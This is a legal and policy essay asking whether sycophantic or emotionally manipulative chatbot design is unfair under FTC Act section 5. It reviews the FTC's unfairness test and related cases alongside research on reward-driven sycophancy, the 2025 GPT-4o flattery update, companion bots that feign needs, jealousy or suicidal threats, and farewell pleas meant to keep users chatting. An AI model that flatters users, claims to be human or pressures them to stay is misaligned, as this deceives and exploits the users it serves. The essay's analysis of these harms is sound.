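# Is sycophantic or emotionally manipulative chatbot design an unfair practice?

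## The three-part test and where it came from

In United States consumer law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A practice can be unfair even if the business said nothing false. Regulators have applied this standard to tractors, termite contracts and telephone bills. A newer question is whether it also applies to the design of some chatbots.

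Critics have complained about several features of these products. Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning they agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Companies design or market companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Some companies are also accused of engagement-maximizing design, meaning they choose features because they increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. Critics fear that some users come to depend on the product, find it hard to cut back, and let it displace other people and activities.

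The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and its staff saw early on that the ban might apply to manipulative chatbots. In *The Luring Test*, a post on the agency's business blog, Atleson warned companies that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their own goals. Atleson wrote the post as an attorney in the FTC's advertising division, so it is not legally binding, unlike the statute and the FTC's decisions under it.

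### The words of the statute

The ban stands in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the U.S. Code's *Title 15* prints as section 45. Subsection (a) outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". For decades the statute left the word "unfair" undefined. Since 1994 subsection (n), which lawyers cite as 15 U.S.C. 45(n), has barred the FTC from declaring a practice unfair unless three things are true:

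- the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers";
- the injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves";
- the injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

A practice that fails any one of these conditions is not legally unfair, however distasteful it may be. The phrase "is likely to cause" allows the FTC to act before the damage is complete. The subsection also allows the FTC to consider established public policies along with all the other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. State laws against manipulative companion chatbots could therefore support a finding that such chatbots injure people, but they could not replace proof of the injury.

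The test does not require intent. Many developers use preference training, which adjusts a model toward the answers that human raters or users score higher. This can produce a flattering product even if the developer had no wish to flatter anyone. That developer is in the same legal position as one who set out to make users dependent, provided the injury, the avoidability and the benefits are the same. Atleson noted in passing that the agency was concerned about firms that steer people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not". Evidence of what a company knew can still help to show that harm was likely, and knowledge also matters when the FTC seeks money penalties.

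### Cigarettes and children's television

Congress added the words "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, but for the next quarter of a century the FTC seldom distinguished unfair practices from deceptive ones. Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, has pointed out that it largely ignored the "or" and called whatever it objected to "unfair and deceptive".

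That changed with cigarettes. In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and a week later the FTC proposed a rule requiring health warnings on packs and in advertisements. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, recounts that the FTC issued the final rule in July, but Congress asked for a delay and then passed its own labeling law with a milder warning. The FTC's rule never took effect.

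The FTC's official explanation of its 1964 cigarette rule outlasted the rule itself. It listed three factors that made a practice unfair: whether it offends public policy, whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injures consumers. In 1972 the Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*, a case the agency lost. The Court didn't explain how to weigh the factors and, on Beales's reading, suggested that any one of them might be enough. The FTC could then condemn a practice as unscrupulous without measuring its harm or considering its benefits. Under that version of the law, it would have been easy to argue that a chatbot that flatters lonely people for a monthly fee is unfair.

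The agency tested its new power in 1978 by proposing restrictions on television advertising to children, as Beales (2004) describes in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*. The proposal would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand what selling is. For audiences with many older children, it would have banned advertisements for the foods most dangerous to teeth and required advertisers of other sugared foods to pay for balancing health or nutrition messages. The *Washington Post* wrote that the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse, briefly closing it in 1980, and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for any rule in that proceeding or a substantially similar one.

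The FTC dropped the proposal in 1981, after receiving more than 60,000 pages of comments. Its staff had concluded that children aged six and under cannot understand and evaluate an advertisement's persuasive message, but also that they could not write a workable rule. *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006) gives the account of the official who ran the proceeding. Only one program, *Captain Kangaroo*, drew an audience of which about half were very young. To cover the Saturday morning cartoons, the ban would have had to apply wherever young children made up about 19 percent of viewers, which would have removed advertisements from programs that older children and adults mostly watched. A chatbot talks to one user at a time, so there is no mixed audience, but the provider still has to work out how old that user is.

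Historians of the agency disagree about what went wrong. Beales blames a proposal that the public widely saw as overreaching, and contrasts it with successful FTC cases about practices that parents could not control, such as advertisements that urged children to run up charges on the family telephone bill. Westen thinks the reasons were mainly political, and recalls that the industries opposed to the rule raised $16 million, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. In *The Folklore of Unfairness*, Herrine (2021) argues that the initiatives of the 1970s were popular, that the businesses whose profits they threatened organized the backlash, and that the FTC's remaining power was stronger than most lawyers assume. Herrine argues that the main restraint since then has been the ideology of the agency's leaders.

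The quarrel matters more for predicting how boldly anyone will use the test than for its wording, which Congress has since set by statute. The FTC's current leadership leans toward caution. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025), the agency's head of consumer protection, said while discussing privacy that the FTC should use section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence satisfies the balancing test in 45(n). Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) revived the old "national nanny" insult to criticize an FTC proposal to treat undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception.

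### The 1980 statement

With its powers in danger, the FTC rewrote its unfairness standard in December 1980, in a letter to two senators signed by all five commissioners. The letter, which became known as the Policy Statement on Unfairness (FTC, 1980), revised the three factors from the cigarette rule. Consumer injury became the main factor and was sufficient by itself if it passed the three tests that now appear in the statute. Public policy became mainly a source of evidence about injury, and the FTC would rely heavily on a policy only if it was clear, formally established and widely shared, so a single state's law would not be enough. The commissioners abandoned the factor about immoral or unscrupulous conduct, explaining that the agency had never rested a case on it alone and that such conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy.

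The letter also explained the three tests. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but it can also mean unwarranted risks to health and safety, or a small harm to a large number of people. Emotional impact ordinarily does not qualify. The benefits test considers both the practice and the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

The commissioners' explanation of avoidability shows what the whole test is for. They wrote that the agency normally relies on consumers to compare their options and reject what does not suit them, and that it steps in to stop seller behavior that "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free decisions. Some sellers, for example, withhold critical information. Some coerce buyers, like the furnace company whose servicemen took furnaces apart and would not reassemble them until the owner agreed to buy parts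 or services. Others exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, as with the promotion of fraudulent cures to cancer patients. A footnote adds a dance studio whose teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room without signing a contract.

These are the closest examples a complaint about a manipulative chatbot could cite, but they are not very close. A message that makes a user feel guilty about logging off is considerably less coercive than locking someone in a room. The FTC also conceded that undue influence in advertising and promotion is hard to define, and committed to acting there only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

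The test has two filters. The first keeps the FTC out of markets where buyers can look after themselves. Beales applies it to fast food and fast cars. Someone might argue that both do more harm than good, but in Beales's view people who could have chosen otherwise are entitled to their choice, and if any institution overrules them, it should be Congress. The second filter applies even when buyers can't protect themselves, and it bars the FTC from stopping a practice if doing so would harm consumers more than the practice does. Congress wrote this scheme into the statute in 1994, when it reauthorized the agency for the first time in fourteen years. It also removed a provision of the 1980 letter that had let a sufficiently clear public policy support a case on its own.

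### Unfair but not deceptive: the tractor case

The leading illustration is *International Harvester*, which the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984) reports in full. Harvester made gasoline tractors with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine. In ordinary use the fuel could get hot enough to boil, building up pressure in the tank. If the driver then loosened the cap, fuel could shoot out in what engineers called a geyser, which rose twenty feet in one company test. The engine could ignite this fuel in several ways.

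Harvester began to receive reports in 1955, and the FTC's judge found that by 1963 the company had a duty to tell its customers. It had sent a bulletin in 1958, but only to dealers. From 1963 the manuals for new tractors warned against opening a hot tank but did not mention geysers, and owners of older models received nothing. The company did not write to customers until 1980, when it described the danger to some 630,000 of them and offered a free replacement cap. By then geysers had burned at least twelve people, one of whom died.

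The commissioners held that this silence was not deceptive. A seller who says nothing can still deceive if the circumstances imply a claim, and offering a tractor for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for use. But Harvester had made about 1.3 million of these tractors, and the known injury rate over more than forty years was below 0.001 percent, so the implied claim was true. That left a "pure omission", meaning a subject on which the company had said nothing. The commissioners declined to treat pure omissions as deception because buyers can hold mistaken beliefs about countless things, and a duty to correct them all would fill every advertisement with disclaimers.

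Under the unfairness test, the commissioners could weigh the harm from this one omission against the cost of a warning. Death and severe burns counted as substantial injury, even with so few victims. The warning program had cost about $2.8 million, which the commissioners thought was not large compared with the injuries it could have prevented. A clear line in the manual might have cost even less.

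Avoidability was the difficult element. Any driver could have stayed safe by leaving the cap on, as the newer manuals advised. The commissioners answered that people must know why a precaution matters as well as how to take it. Farmers had opened hot tanks many times without trouble, and one testified to loosening the cap several times a day to stop the hissing. They could not reasonably avoid a danger they did not know about. The same reasoning can answer the argument that a user can always close the app, but only where the user does not understand the risk of staying.

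The commissioners found a violation and then issued no order. Harvester had already given an adequate warning, and the industry had moved to diesel.

### One chatbot, two charges

The opinion describes deception as a "streamlined subset" of unfairness, which is broader but requires more proof. Under the policy statement the FTC (1983) adopted a year earlier, a deceptive practice is a claim, omission or act that is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. To show deception, the agency need not prove actual injury or weigh benefits, on the theory that a material falsehood almost always harms buyers and almost never helps them.

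In an invented example, a company sells a companion chatbot by subscription and advertises that it never tries to keep users longer than they wish to stay. In fact, the company's engineers have tuned the model to prolong conversations. Every night, when a user types that it is time for bed, the chatbot replies with a plea for ten more minutes. Some users lose sleep for months and fall ill.

On a deception charge, the FTC would compare the advertisement with the chatbot's tuning. The advertisement's claim is specific and false, and it concerns something a buyer would care about. The FTC would not need to consider the lost sleep or the pleasure that other users take in the conversations. The company's motive is irrelevant here too.

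If the advertisement had promised only a caring friend, the deception charge would be much harder to prove. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, the vague boasting that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. On this view, the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence that consumers hear an implied promise in such language before it can find one. If the company had advertised nothing about its design, it could call its silence a pure omission and cite *International Harvester*. The FTC might still challenge what the chatbot tells users, such as a false statement that a human is waiting for the reply.

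The unfairness charge is the same in each version because it concerns the nightly pleading and its effects. The FTC would have to prove that the messages caused the illness or were likely to, that users could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the design's benefits to users do not outweigh it. This would take much more work than proving deception, but an order against the unfair practice could forbid the pleading itself. The company could cure the deception by withdrawing the advertisement, without changing the model.

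### Who enforces the test, and what a finding leads to

Only the FTC can enforce section 5 directly. Private individuals cannot sue under it, and state attorneys general rely on their states' consumer-protection laws, many of which resemble it. Under the procedure set out in the U.S. Code, the FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to cease and desist. The company can ask a federal court of appeals to review the order, but the court must accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

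Such an order carries no fine for what the company has already done. Section 45 allows civil penalties in three situations. The first is when a company breaks a final order against it. The second is when it breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices and knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct. The third is when it does something the FTC has already condemned in a final order against anyone, with actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

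None of these routes is usually available for a new kind of practice. The last route also excludes consent orders, which the FTC uses to settle cases. If the agency settled with one chatbot maker over manipulative design, that company would face penalties for breaking the terms, but the FTC could not use the settlement as a basis for fining a competitor with the same design.

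## Naming the practice: flattery, cultivated dependence and pressure to stay

Complaints about chatbots usually begin with a transcript. A popular chatbot produces so many replies that some will be appalling whatever its maker does, so one bad conversation proves only that the model can produce one. Section 5 forbids unfair acts and practices by a business, and a cease-and-desist order has to specify what the company must stop doing. The complaint therefore has to identify something the company built, chose or left in place that keeps producing such replies.

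Critics often treat three different designs as one. Flattery arises mostly while a developer trains the model. Dependence comes from features a company adds around the model, such as a persona and memory. Farewell tactics are messages that pressure or tempt users to stay when they say goodbye. These tactics are the easiest to count because they occur at one identifiable moment.

### How training can reward agreement

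A developer first trains a model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Preference training usually follows. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

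If raters like agreement, that taste passes through every step. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training). The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and the more often raters prefer one answer to another, the wider the gap between their scores. In the idealized case, training then changes the chatbot's original probabilities, π_base, as follows:

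π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

β measures how hard the developer trains toward the score. In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees 30 percent of the time before this training. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 percent of the time. In the simplest version of the mathematical model, training at β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 39 percent, and β = 3 raises it to 59 percent. Training has turned the raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the product, although nobody asked for flattery.

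The same training reduces flattery where raters reward correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

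Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute how much flattery comes from preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Once fine-tuned on example answers, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had also seen between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference examples. The findings may not carry over to large commercial models. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have picked up some of their bias from that earlier preference training.

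If flattery comes from raters' tastes, a developer can argue that it gave people what they wanted. That argument is harder to make if flattery comes from the example answers, because the developer chose them. But even in the first case, the developer decides whose ratings to collect and how much they count. It is safer to base a complaint on the released product's tendency to flatter than on one stage of its training.

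### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of how a flattering model reached the public. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a longer post-mortem on May 2.

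According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The resulting model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

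Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company released the model despite the testers' unease because the users who tried it liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

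The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

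A regulator could use this account as an admission of what caused the flattery. A complaint could name the practice as releasing an update based on user approval without testing for a known risk, a choice the account attributes to identifiable people. The account does not establish that the flattery injured anyone, and a company that reverses a mistake in under a week is a poor target for an order. The company's conduct would look much worse if it had left the update in place for a year.

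### Features that cultivate dependence

Cultivated dependence depends less on the model's training than on what the company builds around it. A persona gives the chatbot a name, a face and a history, and a memory brings what the user has disclosed into later conversations. The app can message the user unprompted, and it can charge for more messages, more explicit pictures or a more lifelike avatar. Atleson, in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, called offering bots that perform as if human "a deliberate design choice" and warned companies not to use people's attachment to such bots to sell them more services.

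For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, and others used general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

Many participants described chatbots that claimed to have needs. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began reassuring it. A woman said she worried that she would die alone, and her companion told her, "you have me", after which she began to think of it as a person. Another felt cared for because her companion brought up small details she had mentioned much earlier. A fourth, while visiting her boyfriend,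 received notifications asking why she was with someone else.

The clearest link to money came from a user who recalled that her companion chatbot would start quarrels and then block her. Winning it back used up her daily free messages, and she then had to pay for more. Her recollection alone cannot show that quarrels raised sales or that the company kept them for that reason, but if the company's records showed both, this would be a strong candidate for an unfair practice.

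Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that several products repeatedly behaved this way toward these users. The sample is small, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The researchers saw no company documents, and a model trained on romantic fiction might produce jealous messages without anyone designing it to. The study is best read as a catalog of behavior to look for. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) turns similar behavior into pass-or-fail criteria, including whether a chatbot claims feelings, expresses longing, or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from parents.

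Larger collections of chat logs suggest why a company might tolerate such behavior. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience were also associated with longer conversations. These are correlations, and users who are already absorbed may both invite such messages and stay longer.

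### Farewell tactics

The evidence is strongest for farewell tactics, because researchers can repeatedly say goodbye to an app and count the different kinds of reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps this way: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and two people independently judged whether each was manipulative.

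Across the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, or 37.4 percent. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Counting all six apps, the share is about 31 percent. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

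| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back or refuses permission to go | 13.4% |
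| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some replies evidently combined tactics. The tactics also vary greatly in seriousness. A friendly host might say "You're leaving already?" A companion that describes grabbing the user's arm is closer to the dance studio in the FTC's 1980 statement, although the user can still close the app. A complaint that treated the whole 37.4 percent as equally coercive would be easy to attack.

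The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, in conversations with no prior history, so De Freitas and colleagues reasonably infer that they were default behavior. In separate experiments, they found that such messages keep people chatting. The audit can't show how often real users encounter these tactics, since most people leave without saying goodbye. Across three collections of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent included a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest ones included one, so the heaviest users are probably the most exposed.

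### How 2026 models behave in tests

The GPT-4o episode and the farewell audit both date from 2025, and models change quickly. DarkBench, an earlier benchmark, tested 14 models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they appeared in roughly half of conversations. More recent tests of products in use in the second half of 2026 show large differences between companies.

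*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. It checked the replies for flattery, claims of emotion, offers to replace human relationships, hooks to prolong the conversation and similar behavior. xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3 percent of the checks. Grok 4.7, released nineteen months later, failed 13.8 percent, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 percent, little better than a version released in February, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen remained around 60 percent. Overall, the models failed 54 percent of the checks for flattery and 63 percent of those for replacing human relationships. The researchers chose messages that older models had handled badly, so these are not the rates an ordinary user would encounter.

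Judging a chatbot by a single reply can also miss sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure each of eight models over five messages by insisting, pleading or citing experience. The models failed between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios built to provoke sycophancy. About 94 percent of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply.

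Measured sycophancy depends heavily on the test. *FIGS* treats sympathy as proper and counts only unwarranted agreement, praise or advice as sycophancy, whereas an older benchmark, ELEPHANT, also counts emotional validation. Simple factual probes now detect little sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored zero on 22 of 24 such measurements. Many researchers test models through a programming interface, while consumers use an app with its own instructions and settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that the two give different results, so a regulator should test the app that consumers use.

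Flattery also does not decline steadily as models improve. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. A complaint therefore has to specify which model version and dates it covers.

### When an output becomes the company's practice

Section 5 contains no formula for deciding when a machine's replies count as its maker's conduct. Repetition is the natural place to start. A company can call one cruel message a fluke, but it can't plausibly say that about the roughly 118 manipulative replies that auditors got to 200 farewells on PolyBuzz. The rate need not be high, though, if the product's design is the cause. In *International Harvester*, the fuel tank was in the same place on every tractor, and the known injury rate was below 0.001 percent.

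Evidence of what the company tuned the product to achieve would strengthen the link. A company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot gets the most messages may end up with farewell tactics that no employee wrote, but the company still chose to measure success that way. The audit offers only weak evidence of such tuning. Flourish, which sold no premium features, had no manipulative farewells, but it is a single app. Chai carried advertising, yet it had a lower rate of manipulative farewells than Replika, which carried none.

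A complaint also cannot assume that flattery is good for business. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared a standard chatbot with one they had instructed to be more sycophantic, and participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like. But the ChatGPT users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the version that the company later withdrew. Both findings can be true, since people asking for help with a set task may want something different from people chatting for their own purposes. A regulator would need the company's own data to know which finding applies to its chatbot.

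The three-part test does not require a company to know about the problem, but knowledge makes a product's behavior harder to describe as an accident. In 2025, OpenAI's post-mortems put the whole industry on notice that user ratings can push a model toward agreement. The farewell audit named five apps the same year. A company that has since measured the problem in its own product and carried on is somewhat like Harvester after 1963, which knew about the geysers and did not tell its customers.

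The remaining question is whether the company could have fixed the problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues added an instruction to put accuracy first, the failure rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the models also became colder. On a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini's rate of ignoring or misdescribing what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. A more careful instruction, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tried, with no increase in coldness. They had tuned that instruction to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the size of these effects from a few paragraphs of text makes it difficult for a company to claim that it can do nothing.

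### Flattery nobody intended, and characters users wrote

The unfairness test does not require intent, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying that it never meant its chatbot to flatter users, even though this will often be true, as it was of OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Defining the practice is harder. If it is defined as "sycophancy", almost every chatbot on the market engages in it, and a company ordered to stop would not know how kind its chatbot could legally be.

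A narrower description avoids this. The practice could be defined as abandoning a well-supported answer because the user insists, without offering any new fact or argument. That would not cover comforting someone whose marriage has ended. On average, the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested abandoned answers this way in a third of the sycophancy scenarios. A developer can measure the behavior before release, and an order can forbid releasing a model that exceeds a stated rate on, say, medical questions.

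Characters written by users raise a different problem. In the most alarming episode that Chen and Hiniker report, a Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself if the user left. Another user had created the character from a mentally ill figure in a novel. But the company's model generated the threat, its software offered the character to someone who didn't know the book, and the company set the limits on what any character may say. These facts count against a defense that the company only provided the platform.

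A company's responsibility for a character's behavior should depend on who asked for that behavior. An adult who writes a jealous lover for private use has asked for the jealousy, and the design code behind Huang and colleagues' benchmark would let an informed adult override its defaults in this way. Someone who picks a popular character from the app's front page has not asked for that behavior. The auditors tested PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai through popular characters shown on the screen, so their figures for those three apps combine the model's own tendencies with what the characters' creators wrote.

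A regulator could test whether pleas to stay come from a character's written description by sending the same farewells to many characters, including some whose descriptions contain nothing clingy or possessive. If those mild characters also plead with users to stay, the cause must be the model or the company's own instructions. If only the possessive characters do, the charge would have to concern how the company promotes them and whether it lets them resist a goodbye.

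## Which injuries the law counts

Once the FTC has identified a practice, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. People who object to manipulative chatbots describe at least seven kinds of harm. The 1980 statement and later cases suggest roughly this order, from those that most easily qualify to those that seldom do.

| Alleged harm | Does it count as injury? | What a complaint would have to show |
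|---|---|---|
| Purchases made under emotional pressure | Yes | Users would not have bought without the pressure |
| Death, self-harm and other physical harm | Yes, and so does a serious risk of it | The design contributed to the harm or the risk |
| Worse judgment | Through its consequences | Flattery led to decisions that cost users money or health |
| Dependence | Probably, if it amounts to illness | Diagnosis or treatment, or lost sleep, work or schooling |
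| Lost time | Uncertain | Users tried to leave, and staying cost them something more |
| Damaged relationships | Seldom by themselves | A measurable loss that followed from the damage |
| Distress | Not ordinarily | Tangible harm alongside the distress |

### Money and physical harm

In its 1980 statement, the FTC gave the example of sellers who coerce people into buying things they do not want. The quarrels that led one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees to pay for extra messages would fit that example if the company's records confirmed the user's account. Most subscribers presumably get something they want, so the injury would be only the extra spending that the pressure caused, not the whole subscription.

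Physical harm also counts, and the FTC can act before it happens. The statement cites a 1973 case against Philip Morris, which had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get them. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases* notes that the agency acted although no child had been injured. The company settled, so no court reviewed the theory.

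A death linked to a chatbot is therefore an injury the law counts, and the argument will be about its cause. In a letter to the FTC, the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. According to the letter, which relies on press reports, a chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a false address to meet at. He suffered fatal injuries on the way. The false assurances could support a deception charge. For an unfairness charge, the FTC would have to trace the death to something in the product's design, such as a persona that the company allowed to claim it was human.

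Companies will often answer that the user, or an existing illness, caused the harm. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected similar defenses in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (McKeown, 2010). Neovi ran Qchex, a website that created and delivered checks without properly verifying that the user controlled the bank account. The company argued that only its users created the checks. Judge McKeown answered that, by this logic, a publishing house does not create books, because it needs an author's text to print them. Neovi also argued that thieves already had the victims' bank details, so the victims would have had to spend time protecting their accounts anyway. The court held that a company cannot defend itself by saying someone else would have harmed the victims.

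A chatbot company therefore could not escape liability just because the user typed the prompts. But the FTC would still have to prove that the design made things worse, which is easy to see with a fraudulent check but much harder with a suicide.

### The rule on emotional harm

Under the 1980 statement, distress and similarly subjective harms are not usually enough to make a practice unfair. For example, the FTC said it would not seek to ban an advertisement for offending some viewers' tastes or social beliefs.

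A footnote makes an exception for extreme cases "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated", in which emotional effects "might possibly" support a finding of unfairness. For comparison, it cites the federal debt-collection statute, which bans harassing late-night telephone calls. Pleading notifications that a companion app sends through the night are somewhat like those calls, although the user can turn them off.

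The statement does not explain how to classify mental illness. Severe depression and psychosis seem better classified as health injuries than as emotional impacts, since both need treatment and can end in death. A user's sadness that a companion chatbot was cold is plainly an emotional impact. A complaint would be stronger if it documented hospital admissions, treatment bills and missed work than if it relied on users' accounts of how they felt.

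### Accusearch, revenge pornography and Fortnite

A federal court in Wyoming gave emotional harm more weight in a case against Accusearch, whose website, Abika.com, sold people's telephone records without their consent. According to the FTC's summary of the ruling (2008), the judge found many "substantial and real" emotional harms. But the judge also found that stalkers and abusers had endangered some victims, and that people had spent money changing carriers and securing their accounts. The court did not have to decide whether distress alone would have been enough.

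Accusearch appealed but did not dispute the finding of injury. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (Hartz, 2009), the appeals court rejected the company's other arguments and upheld the judgment. The finding on emotional harm therefore has only the authority of one trial court.

The FTC has also brought cases over harm that is hard to measure in money. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (Wilson, 2022) lists several, including a 2018 complaint against EMP Media over revenge pornography. Publishing someone's intimate pictures humiliates them even if they lose no money. It also exposes them to harassment and stalking, so this case, too, involves dangers besides distress.

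The closest precedent for chatbots is the case against Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Epic Games, Inc* (2022), filed on behalf of the FTC, alleged that Epic matched children with strangers and left voice and text chat on by default, and that other players then bullied, threatened and sexually harassed children. The complaint also counted children's exposure to "psychologically traumatizing issues, such as suicide and self-harm" as harm.

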